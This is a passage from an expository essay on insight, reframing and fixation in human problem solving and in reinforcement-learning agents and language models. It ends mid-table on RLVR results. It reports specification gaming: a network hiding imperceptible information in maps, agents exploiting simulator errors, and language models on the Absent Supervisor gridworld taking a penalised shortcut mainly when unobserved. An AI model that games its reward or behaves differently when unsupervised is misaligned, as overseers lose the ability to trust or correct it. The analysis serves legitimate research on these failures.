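Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, describe two ways people can come to see a problem differently. In constraint relaxation, people stop obeying a rule that the problem doesn't impose. Someone who must get through a locked door in an emergency may stop looking for the key and look for an axe. In chunk decomposition, people break a familiar pattern into its parts, for example by seeing the Roman numeral X as two slanted sticks.

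To test the account, the researchers gave twenty students false sums in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The students had to make each sum true by moving one stick. They had up to five minutes for each problem, and later solved a second set of the same types. The table gives an example of each type from the first set.

| False sum | Solution | What the solver has to give up | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
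|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | The numbers are fixed | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | The numbers are fixed, and X is a single unit | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | The numbers and the plus sign are fixed | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | The plus sign is fixed, and an equation has to contain a calculation | 300 seconds | 10 seconds |

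The researchers counted every failure as 300 seconds, so at least half the students failed the last problem in the first set. That problem has only 13 matchsticks, so a program that tried moving each one to every sensible place would probably need no more than a few hundred tries. The students had plenty of time for a search of that size, but the right move wasn't among those they considered.

Knoblich and colleagues had predicted most of this order. They reasoned that an assumption is harder to drop when it governs more of the problem, and that a pattern is harder to break up if its parts mean nothing on their own. They could not predict how the X problem would compare with the two that involve the plus sign. A second experiment with 38 people and new sums gave similar results, with medians of 43, 104, 126 and 300 seconds.

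The second set of problems is weaker evidence than it appears from the times, because the experimenters told students the solution when they ran out of time. The fall from 300 seconds to 10 shows that people keep a new way of seeing the problem once they have it, but many of these students had not found it themselves.

### Leaving out what doesn't matter

Reframing can also shorten a search that was already possible. Amarel (1968), in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, works through an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river. The boat holds two people and can't cross empty. The cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank.

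If we name each of the six people and record which bank each person and the boat are on, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible positions. But the rules depend only on how many missionaries and cannibals are on each bank, so we only need to record the number of missionaries on the left, the number of cannibals on the left, and whether the boat is there. That leaves 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 positions. With 20 people of each kind, naming everyone gives about 2.2 trillion positions, while counting them gives 882.

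Amarel reformulated the puzzle five times. One reformulation halved the depth of the search by using the fact that a solution run backwards is also a solution. The last grouped the crossings into a few standard manoeuvres, so that a solution took at most three manoeuvres and almost no search, however many people had to cross.

He also points out that the original puzzle is hard for people but easy for a program that tries everything. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings, and people tend to get stuck at the sixth, when a missionary and a cannibal have to row back together. This is the only legal move that doesn't undo the previous one, but it looks like a mistake because it reduces the number of people on the far bank from four to two. The apparent loss of progress holds people back, as valleys do optimisers, but an exhaustive program has no trouble with it, even in the clumsier formulation.

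Amarel chose the new formulations himself. He thought a program could carry out some of the steps, such as finding a redundant condition, but wrote that very little was known about how to make a program choose the basic elements. People found the puzzle much easier when he drew the positions as a grid and asked for a path across it. He left open whether the grid would also help a machine.

### Whether reframing is just a larger search

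A sceptic can say that all these people were searching, and that reframing is only search in a larger space. This was Simon's view. He and Allen Newell had described problem solving as a search through a problem space, where the solver applies operations to move from one state to another. Someone who gets stuck because their space contains no solution can search for a better space in much the same way. *Is There a Science of Breakthrough Thinking?* likewise treats problem solving as search, whether or not the problem yields to step-by-step reasoning.

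*AHA!* (Kaplan, 1988) supports this view with a small neural network. The task was to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it, which people often miss because they see the box only as a container. The network could represent the box of tacks as one object or as two, the box and the tacks.

Kaplan varied how strongly he activated each version to imitate an experiment in which people saw a picture of the objects with different labels. All the participants solved the problem when every object was labelled, compared with 85 per cent when there were no labels and 77 per cent when only the tacks were labelled. The network's results followed the same order. It reached a usable idea after generating four ideas in the condition with every object labelled and ten in the condition with no labels, but got stuck after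 11 in the condition with only the tacks labelled.

The network moved between ideas as their activations rose and fell, and its representation of the box changed through the same process, with no special mechanism for insight. But Kaplan had given it both representations in advance, along with a unit for every physically possible idea. The experiment therefore shows that switching between representations can be ordinary search, but not how a system would come up with a representation it lacks.

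The philosopher Margaret Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, distinguishes new combinations of familiar ideas from "impossibilist" creativity, which produces ideas that could not have arisen in the thinker's previous conceptual space. Her best-known example is August Kekulé's discovery that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists thought of such molecules as chains.

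Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, turned Boden's idea into a formal one. Let U be the set of all possible ideas. A set of rules R picks out those that count as the right kind of thing, such as a recognisable tune, and the ideas that R allows make up the conceptual space C. Another set of rules, T, determines how a particular creator gets from one idea to the next, and a third set, E, determines how good each idea is. A creator can then miss a good idea for several reasons:

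- The idea is in C and T leads to it, but the creator hasn't got there yet. A longer search will find it.
- The idea is in C, but T never leads to it. The creator has to change T.
- The idea is outside C. Someone has to change R before it counts as a solution.

A program can write down sets of rules, vary them and judge the results. Wiggins shows that changing R or T is therefore also a search, through sets of rules instead of ideas, so Simon was formally right. In practice, it matters whether a given optimiser carries out this second search and how much computation that takes.

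Most of the optimisers described so far don't search over ways of defining their observations and actions. Murphy's Nintendo program, for example, could not have switched from single frames to ten-frame blocks of button presses, however long it ran, because Murphy had fixed what counted as a move.

An optimiser that can vary its representation may still need too many rollouts to find a useful one. To take invented numbers, suppose that one new representation in every 1,000 would make a strategy easy to find, and that testing each one takes a million rollouts. Finding the strategy this way would take about a billion rollouts. That would be a waste on the 20-move combination lock, which takes about a million random attempts to open. A 40-move lock takes about 1.1 trillion, so reframing would need about a thousandth as many rollouts as guessing.

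Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, also expect the search over representations to be much slower than ordinary search. They drop Wiggins's rules about what counts as valid. In their view, the benzene ring was always allowed, but it was so unusual that Kekulé was unlikely to think of it, so reframing changes how probable each idea is. This fits the definition of obviousness as a high probability in the proposal distribution, and it means that reframing differs from a long search only in degree. The chessboard with missing corners is an exception, because an optimiser that can only place dominoes has zero probability of answering "impossible".

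They also suggest that computers may need reframing less than people do, because people have small working memories and strong biases. The matchstick and river-crossing puzzles support this idea, since a program can try every possibility in both, but large chessboards don't, because they have too many arrangements to try. In people, search and reframing seem to work together. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports that, among 168 people working on a puzzle about rearranging squares, hints about where to search or how to see the problem had little effect when given separately.

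### Why a loophole can look like a brilliant reframing

Wiggins uses the term aberration for cases where a creator's search produces something outside the accepted space. If some of the results are valuable and others are not, he calls it productive aberration. Loopholes fit this description if R is the designer's idea of what counts as walking, racing or exploring. The designer gives the optimiser a score and a set of actions, but usually not R. Dharna and colleagues point out more generally that people respect many constraints nobody has written down, while an agent is limited only by those in the software.

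The humanoid that slid along on its hips is a clear example. Batra and colleagues had assumed that a walking robot must put its feet down, but they asked the algorithm to explore a range of foot contact that included zero.

Batra's team removed the rule that ends an attempt when the torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues explain that this rule saves computing time and helps the algorithm give credit to good steps. Without it, if a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes about on the floor, the penalties for wasted energy count against the earlier walking.

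To invent the hip gait, a person would have to stop assuming that a fall ends the walk and that walking needs feet. The algorithm had no such assumptions and simply chose joint movements, which can push the hips along the floor just as they can swing a leg. Batra's team reframed the problem by removing the rule, and the algorithm then searched the larger space as it always had. An earlier evolutionary search found a similar gait for a six-legged robot, which turned upside down and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground.

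The agent's representation can also contain things that a person's doesn't. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. Monsters in Doom throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The agent found a way of moving that sometimes stopped the monsters from firing, and even put out fireballs that had started to form. It had access to the imitation's internal state, which a human player never sees. The trick depended on errors in the imitation, so it would fail in the real game.

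Dharna and colleagues describe another example, from Chu and colleagues' study of networks that turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into photographs. The system scored better the more closely the final photograph matched the original. Maps leave out details such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof, but the dots reappeared perfectly in the final photograph because the network had hidden them in the map as variations too faint for a person to see. To come up with this trick, a person would have to stop seeing that part of the map as a plain grey patch and treat it as a grid of numbers, which is how the network already processed it.

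This explanation works best for agents early in training. Later, an agent can acquire something that works like an assumption, such as OpenAI Five's habit of avoiding Roshan. That habit would also have kept it from finding a loophole that required approaching Roshan, although an untrained agent might have found it by chance.

### Ideas that an agent has no terms for

The same difference in representation can hide strategies that people find obvious. Dharna and colleagues mention a small tree that blocks a path in Pokémon Red. To get past it, the player has to teach a creature a move called Cut, stand in front of the tree and use the move. Someone who can read will probably connect the word with the tree. An agent that learns from pixels has no reason to connect text in a menu with a shape on the map. NetHack draws a staircase down as ">", which likewise means nothing to a newly initialised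 network.

The agent can carry out the whole procedure with the tree using its existing buttons, but the right sequence of presses is very unlikely, and most of the presses earn no reward by themselves. A designer could change the representation by adding a single action that uses Cut on whatever is in front of the character, or could keep the same buttons and reward the agent for teaching the move.

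If either remedy works, it may still not be clear whether the agent lacked a concept or faced a long search without rewards. The two explanations overlap because a concept can turn a long sequence into one step, so a person who knows what cutting is has a much shorter search than the agent. The claim that an agent lacks a concept therefore needs separate evidence. Researchers could, for example, let the agent use Cut on one tree and then test whether it tries the move on another tree that looks different. An agent that had learned only a sequence of button presses for one place would have to start again on the new tree.

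### When training changes the representation

So far the designer has done most of the reframing. But a representation includes learned features, which change during training. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that most reduces its error or most increases its reward. Can gradient descent reframe a problem without the designer's help?

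The colours of a chessboard give a small example in which it can. Suppose a learner receives two facts about each square: x is 1 if the row number is odd and 0 if it is even, and y is the same for the column. A square is one colour when exactly one of the two is 1, and the other colour when both are 1 or both are 0. Suppose also that the learner can only weigh these facts and add them up, so its score for a square is ax + by + c. To tell the colours apart, it needs a positive score for one colour and a negative score for the other:

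a + c > 0 and b + c > 0

c < 0 and a + b + c < 0

Adding the two conditions on the first line gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the two on the second line gives a + b + 2c < 0. These can't both be true, and swapping positive and negative leads to the same contradiction, so no amount of training will teach this learner the colours.

A network with an extra layer can build new features out of x and y. If one of these features is the product xy, the sum x + y − 2xy is 1 for one colour and 0 for the other. Gradient descent can find a feature like this from examples, and the network can then separate the two colours, which the simpler learner could not do. By the definition above, this is reframing, although nobody searched through representations as a separate step.

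The update rule shows what has to be in place for this to happen. Suppose the network's output is a weighted sum of features, and each feature is φ(w·x), where x is the input, w is a list of adjustable weights and φ is a fixed curve. For each example, gradient descent changes w by an amount proportional to

error × (the feature's weight in the output) × φ′(w·x) × x

where φ′ is the slope of the curve. If any factor is zero, the feature stays as it is. A network that makes no errors on the situations it meets therefore has no reason to change its features. A feature that the output ignores doesn't change at first either, and nor does one that has settled on a flat part of its curve.

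Policy-gradient learning uses the reward minus the average reward in place of an error. On a plateau, where every attempt earns the same reward, that difference is zero, so neither the policy nor the network's features change. This can keep the agent from learning to represent the problem in a way that would help it cross the plateau, unless the designer also trains the network on something else, such as predicting the next screen.

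Features can also have plateaus. Suppose an answer depends on whether an odd number of n switches are on, and all combinations are equally common. Someone who knows the positions of all but one switch can still do no better than a coin toss. A feature that combines most of the switches correctly therefore doesn't improve predictions, so there is little signal to move training towards the complete feature. Networks can learn the answer when n is small, partly because their random starting features already correlate slightly with the right combination. As n grows, this correlation soon becomes too weak for training to use.

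Go offers indirect evidence from large systems, because it shows how programs play and not what their features are. AlphaGo Zero always received the same kind of board as input and chose from the same kinds of move. It replaced some of the corner openings that professionals used, and they had to revise what they thought they knew. But AlphaGo Zero could reach the new openings in small steps, because every game it played ended in a win or a loss that training could use.

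KataGo had to learn many variations of the ring attack separately, so it probably hadn't formed the general concept that lets a person see them as the same trick.

Gradient descent also doesn't change the observations and actions the designer gave the agent. If we trained a network to lay dominoes on the board with the missing corners, it might well learn to distinguish black squares from white. It could then predict which colour would be left over, but it would still have no move for reporting that the task is impossible.

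## How a working strategy hides a better one

An agent may miss a better strategy that its actions allow because a working strategy already directs its search. This failure is called fixation. We can test for it by removing the working strategy and giving the rest of the problem to a similar solver. If that solver finds the better strategy, the problem wasn't too hard, and the working strategy probably kept the original agent from finding the better one.

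### The water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins ran a test of this kind in 1942. He asked people to measure out a set amount of water using three jars of different sizes. In one problem, jars A, B and C held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, leaving 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

Luchins gave people several practice problems with the same solution, B − A − 2C, then problems that also had a shorter solution, and then one that had only the shorter solution. The table shows one problem of each kind, with jar sizes from *Mind the Trap*, a later study that adapted his problems.

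| Problem | A | B | C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Shorter solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Both methods work | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| Only the shorter method works | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 | A − C |

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recount in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that most people kept using the practised method when a simpler one also worked. This took them only a little longer. But many then said that a problem that only the simpler method could solve had no solution, although a control group without the practice solved it quickly. In Luchins's tests of schoolchildren, 58 per cent failed this problem under ordinary conditions. When the experimenters told a class that the test was timed and would affect their grades, 97 per cent failed.

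People who get stuck on one method may still be looking for another. According to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, people who think aloud while looking for another solution keep starting with the wrong jar. Eye-tracking suggests that people who never switch methods also keep attending to the jars used in the old solution.

### Chess players who thought they were looking elsewhere

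Experts show the same effect in their own field. Bilalić and his colleagues gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shortest. One was the smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. It took five moves, while a less familiar sequence took three. The players all noticed the smothered mate quickly, and then said they were looking for something shorter.

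Players who failed to find the three-move win then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that only that win still worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win when both worked | Found it when only the short win worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
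| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

International Masters did about as well with the familiar win on the board as Class A players did without it. Bilalić and colleagues describe this as a loss of about three standard deviations of skill, and a player almost never loses a game to someone that much weaker. The familiar win also slowed experts after it was removed. Those who had already seen the version with it took 78 seconds to solve the version without it, compared with 37 seconds for a similar group who had not.

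To find out why, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eyes of two new groups of Candidate Masters. Everyone given a position with only the shorter win found it, but nobody did when the position also allowed the smothered mate. Players in this second group said they were searching for an alternative, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those that mattered for the shorter win. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention to whatever is relevant to it. People then notice mostly things that fit the idea, which makes it seem right.

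Eye movements don't show what people were thinking, but the comparison between the two positions doesn't depend on the eye-tracking. The effect has limits. *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess* reports that some experts gradually stopped looking at a good familiar move and found the best one. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

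### How training reduces variety

Reinforcement learning creates a similar feedback loop through its training data. As a successful strategy becomes more common, it makes up more of each batch of rollouts, so the policy is trained more on that strategy and gets less evidence about others.

One measure of variety is entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the strategies. The effective number of strategies is exp(H). It is 4 for an agent that uses four strategies equally often, but falls to about 1.2 if training raises one strategy to 97 per cent and leaves the others with 1 per cent each. A batch of 64 rollouts will then contain, on average, about 62 examples of the most common strategy and fewer than one of each of the others.

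Practice also raises the standard that a new strategy has to meet. Suppose the agent's favourite strategy can earn at most 25 points and, with practice, now earns 22. Another strategy could earn 40 after practice but earns 15 on the first attempt. The first update will make the better strategy less probable, because 15 is below the agent's average.

Metoyer's DoorKey experiments, with and without the free reset, closely resemble Luchins's design. But the agents that failed stayed close to random, so they may not have had a settled habit to direct their search.

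### Language models on four small boards

Çağatan and Zhao looked for this kind of narrowing in language models. They turned the boards of Leike and colleagues into text and used GRPO to train freely available Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed the grid as characters, identified which one was the agent and listed the four moves, but did not explain the goal or the rewards. Each attempt lasted at most 50 steps.

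The table gives results for the two larger sizes. The observed score is the reward used in training, and the hidden score measures what the designers wanted. The figures after training are approximate.

| Board and score | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, observed | −24 | 22 | −35 | 22 |
| Boat Race, hidden | −23 | 0 | −29 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, observed | −50 | 25 in two of three runs | −63 | 40 |
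| Absent Supervisor, hidden | −56 | 10 in two of three runs | −63 | 25 |
| Island Navigation | −6 | Still walked into water | −2 | 45 in one run |
| Distributional Shift | −52 | Learned successfully | −52 | Learned successfully |

In Boat Race, models of all four sizes learned to step back and forth over one arrow. Çağatan and Zhao write that training never sampled the policy of completing laps, and they treat this as a failure of exploration. But completing laps earns the same reward as stepping back and forth, so sampling a few laps would not have trained the models to switch. Clumsy laps would even have earned less than well-practised stepping back and forth.

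On the Absent Supervisor board, a shortcut crosses a tile that loses the agent 30 points only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the attempts. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. A model that always takes the shortcut and reaches the goal in s steps averages 50 − s − 15 = 35 − s points. The hidden score deducts the 30 points every time, so it averages 20 − s.

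The 7B model's scores of 25 and 10 both fit this pattern if it needed about ten steps. If so, it missed a better strategy under its own reward, which was to go the long way round when the supervisor was present. The extra steps would have lowered its score by far less than 30 points.

The 14B model scored about 40, so it can't always have taken the shortcut, which would earn less than 35. Its hidden score is 15 points lower, as we would expect if it took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. It must therefore have taken the long route in most supervised attempts. It had evidently discovered that route and used it when it scored higher, although Çağatan and Zhao write that the model settled on the exploit before discovering the safe policy. The model gamed the specification without missing a better alternative, since about 40 is also the maximum observed score they list.

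Island Navigation has no loophole, because the reward and the designers' aim are the same. The model has to reach a goal while avoiding water, which ends the attempt. The smaller models seemed to mistake water for the goal. Walking into water after two steps loses only 2 points, while wandering for 50 steps loses 50, so GRPO reinforced the quick ending whenever no attempt in the same group scored higher.

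A single success would have changed this comparison. If three rollouts end in the water with −2 points each and the fourth reaches the goal with 45, the group's average is 9.75. The success gets a weight of about +35 and the others about −12 each, before GRPO rescales them. Training therefore favoured ending in the water only while the models hardly ever reached the goal.

### Remedies that did not work

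Çağatan and Zhao tried four changes to the training. The first was finer credit assignment. Ordinary GRPO judges a whole rollout by its total reward, so they switched to GiGPO, which also compares different actions taken from the same position by rollouts in the same group. They tested it on Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation, and the models settled on the same behaviour as before. If no rollout in the group tries the better action, GiGPO can't compare it with the others.

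The researchers also rewrote the prompt to encourage exploration, telling the model to think about unexplored parts of the grid and to question whether the obvious move was best. On Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first but returned to the shortcut once it had found it. Letting the model see its last ten steps instead of its last two didn't help either. These tests provide little evidence about fixation in the unsupervised attempts, because the shortcut scores best there and more exploration should lead to it.

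The last remedy was an entropy bonus, which adds a reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. The models reached the same results as before with a coefficient of 0.01, but with 0.1 they wrote incoherent text and their rewards swung wildly.

Çağatan and Zhao point out that this bonus encourages variety in individual words, whereas a new strategy requires a sustained change of direction. If that change takes five unusual moves in a row, and the bonus raises the chance of each one to 10 per cent, the model will still complete it in only 1 attempt in 100,000. The sentences may become unreadable before the bonus is large enough to make such changes common.

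### Whether competence closes off exploration

Çağatan and Zhao blame these failures on the models' initial competence. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so in their view it settles on a good-enough strategy before it has seen the alternatives. An agent that started with random behaviour would wander and might come across them.

Their own results before training don't fit this well, because some of the models were consistent but hardly competent. On Absent Supervisor, the untrained 1.5B model averaged exactly −50 points in every set of test attempts, the score for using all 50 steps without reaching the goal. On Distributional Shift, where the agent has to get round a lake of lava, three of the four sizes averaged almost exactly −52, the score for stepping into the lava on the second move.

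The untrained models seemed to have narrow habits, which could restrict exploration whether or not the habits were good. But these habits didn't prevent learning, since models of every size learned to cross the lava board. The untrained 14B model scored −2.1 on Island Navigation with no variation between sets of attempts, so it was almost certainly walking straight into the water. It still learned to reach the goal in one training run. The habits may also have been less narrow than they looked, if the tests used the same low randomness as the checks made during training.

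Group size could matter as much as the models' habits. GRPO compared only four rollouts at a time. If a model tries a strategy in 1 per cent of rollouts, a group of four will include it about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a group of 64. The training also penalised models for moving too far from their original behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao report no tests of larger groups or of training without this penalty, so the failures could come partly from the training set-up.

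The evidence about size is also limited. The 7B model had three runs per board, but the 14B model had three on only two boards, and cost ended its Boat Race and Absent Supervisor runs before training had settled. Çağatan and Zhao are cautious about the single 14B run that solved Island Navigation, but that run and the near-maximal score on Absent Supervisor are reasons to doubt their broader claim that size doesn't help.

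Following Luchins, researchers could test fixation directly by training the same model on the same board with a wall across the shortcut, to see whether it learns the long way round. If it does, they could reopen the shortcut and look only at supervised attempts. Çağatan and Zhao didn't run this comparison.

### Models that stop looking too soon

A language model can also settle on a strategy within a single attempt. Çağatan and Zhao tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on Boat Race without any training. From step 36 of one attempt, it moved back and forth between two cells, and it continued after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating.

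JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested this more systematically. They gave models a fixed number of queries and scored them on the best result they found. The models knew the rules and the number of queries. There were three tasks:

- **HillSearch:** find the highest point of a hidden curve by asking for its height at chosen places. One narrow peak is 20 units high and seven wider decoys are at most 5.
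- **TreeSearch:** explore a tree of 772 nodes by querying neighbours of nodes already seen. Some branches start well and then barely improve, while others start badly and lead to the highest rewards.
- **MaxSatSearch:** set 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which requires four particular variables to be right at once.

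The simple programs written for comparison explore broadly and then concentrate on what looks best. One of them, HillSearch, makes 80 per cent of its queries at points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point found so far.

The table gives average scores for 48 queries, as a share of the maximum. In each pair, the first score comes from one continuous run and the second from splitting the 48 queries between four separate runs and keeping the best result.

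| Model | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.45 / 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.31 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.96 | 0.62 / 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, more reasoning | 0.58 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Simple program, one run | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

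In single runs, all ten models or settings that JafariRaviz and colleagues tested did worse than the simple programs. In a failed HillSearch attempt, Qwen2.5-7B explored for its first six queries and then spent the other 42 near local peaks. In TreeSearch, once it entered a branch, it tended to follow that branch to the end, even if the branch was poor. Extra queries helped the models less than they helped the programs.

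Part of the failure on MaxSatSearch comes from a plateau where the model gets no credit for setting only three of the four crucial variables correctly. A random guess gets all four right 1 time in 16, so 48 independent guesses would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B changed only a few variables between guesses, which gave it far fewer independent chances.

The split runs are better evidence of fixation. Four separate runs can't do better than the best possible single run, because a single run could make all the same queries. Yet splitting usually helped. It raised GPT-5's score on TreeSearch from 0.63 to 0.94, though it didn't improve the model's score on MaxSatSearch. The model, the task and the total number of queries were the same, but each new run started without seeing what the earlier ones had found.

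Forgetting earlier attempts and starting again can help when early queries produce a disproportionate share of a run's successes. Suppose a full run succeeds 20 per cent of the time and a run with a quarter of the queries succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Four short runs use as many queries as one full run, but the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

Models may also get worse as their input grows longer. JafariRaviz and colleagues tested this by periodically replacing Qwen2.5-7B's history with a summary, which raised the model's best HillSearch score from 0.33 to 0.62. But the HillSearch summaries also included a list of unexplored gaps and a question about whether the search was stuck, so either explanation could account for the gain.

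The comparison also favoured the programs because the people who wrote them knew about the traps. The main results come from one instance of each task, although tests on 50 instances showed the same overall pattern. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

### When persistence is the right policy

Fixation looks foolish after someone has pointed out the better strategy, but people and agents have to decide whether to search before they know that one exists. Suppose looking for a shorter method costs c seconds and succeeds with probability f, and the method would save s seconds on each of n remaining problems. Searching is worthwhile on average only if

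n × f × s > c

If a one-minute search has an even chance of finding a method that saves ten seconds per problem, searching saves time on average only when more than 12 problems are left. Someone with only a few jar problems to go would be right to keep using the old method as long as it works.

Bilalić and colleagues similarly argue that familiar solutions let experts respond quickly, and that people in complicated situations usually look for a solution that is good enough. In chess, a forced checkmate in five moves wins the game just as surely as one in three. But the unusual instruction to find the shortest solution doesn't explain the effect, because the players showed similar losses of skill on other problems where the experimenters asked for the best solution.

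This defence depends on what resources the search uses and what the score rewards. In *Failing to Explore*, only the best result counted, so a model that kept querying points around a low peak it had already measured used up queries without improving its score.

The defence also assumes that the searcher knows how well its present strategy is doing. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations of scientific communities in which each scientist's theory was a small neural network. The scientists judged theories by the data collected so far and tended to run new experiments where their own theory already worked, so they overestimated how good their theories were. Communities with a stronger preference for copying apparently successful theories discarded bad ones efficiently, but they explored a narrower range and failed to find better ones.

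## What reinforcement learning can bring out of a language model

A newly initialised network playing NetHack has to discover the use of stairs by chance, but a language model was probably trained on players' advice to go down them. Its proposal distribution reflects human writing, so from the first rollout it is likely to propose many of the strategies a person would try first. People also write about loopholes, such as saving money by booking a flight through their real destination and skipping the last leg, or passing a programming test without writing a working program. A model trained on this text can start with a high proposal probability q for published tricks as well as for common-sense strategies.

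A model may be capable of a strategy but unlikely to use it on a given task. The small model in the CHERRL experiments could write a blessing phrase almost every time it was asked to, but on one set of tasks it never learned to exploit the bonus for including one. To work out what training adds, we need to know both what the base model can do and how often it does it on the training prompts.

### Counting what a model can solve

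Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They often measure its effect with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then for that problem

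pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k measures the share of problems the model can solve at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training raises its success on A to 90 per cent and lowers its success on B to zero.

| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
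| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. Researchers call this a crossover.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. If a problem has only 11 possible answers, guessing at random gives a pass@1 of 9 per cent but a pass@32 of 95 per cent. Researchers therefore have to check some of the reasoning as well as the answers.

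### Crossovers in trained models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports crossovers in mathematics, programming and problems that combine text with pictures. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 per cent higher than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

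They read through the reasoning to rule out lucky guesses. Of the 25 hardest problems each model could solve in the GSM8K benchmark, the base model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24, and the trained model for 23. They also measured how probable the base model found the trained model's answers, word by word. Those answers looked like the base model's more typical answers, but this test covered only two problems.

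Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes the model sample correct reasoning more often but doesn't give it new ways to reason. It also makes the model's output less varied, as in fixation, but this didn't fully explain the crossovers, because the trained model still fell behind at large k when they made its output as random as the base model's. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise pass@k well above the base model's.

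A crossover can occur even if training taught the model to solve new problems, because pass@k is an average over problems. Suppose the trained model in the example also learned to solve a third problem that the base model never solves, but lost a fourth that the base model solves occasionally. At large k, the base model would still solve three problems and the trained model two. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise treats crossovers as a sign that training redistributes success between problems, not as a ceiling on what the base model can do.

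*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training. Part of this could be luck, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 500 has a 60 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and then a 40 per cent chance of being solved in the next 256 without any training. Luck is less likely to explain a second result, that pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks when the updates came only from the group of problems with no successes in eight rollouts.

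### Choosing between known strategies

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, any gain in pass@1 must lower success on some problem. It assumes all problems share one distribution over strategies, which training shifts exponentially towards the strategies that earn more reward. Suppose one strategy solves only type A problems, which make up 80 per cent of the set, and another solves only the rest, type B. If the model uses each strategy half the time, it solves half the problems on average. If training raises its use of the first strategy to 90 per cent, average success rises to 74 per cent, but success on type B falls from 50 to 10 per cent.

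A model that can tell the types apart doesn't have to make this trade. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model arithmetic problems in which unfamiliar symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. In evaluation problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number. In inversion problems, it saw the result and had to find the starting number.

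The researchers first taught some copies of the model to reason forwards from the start, some to reason backwards from the result, and some to do either at random. They then used reinforcement learning to train all the copies on longer problems, rewarding only correct answers. The table shows accuracy on longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Reasoning taught beforehand | Inversion, before | Inversion, after | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after |
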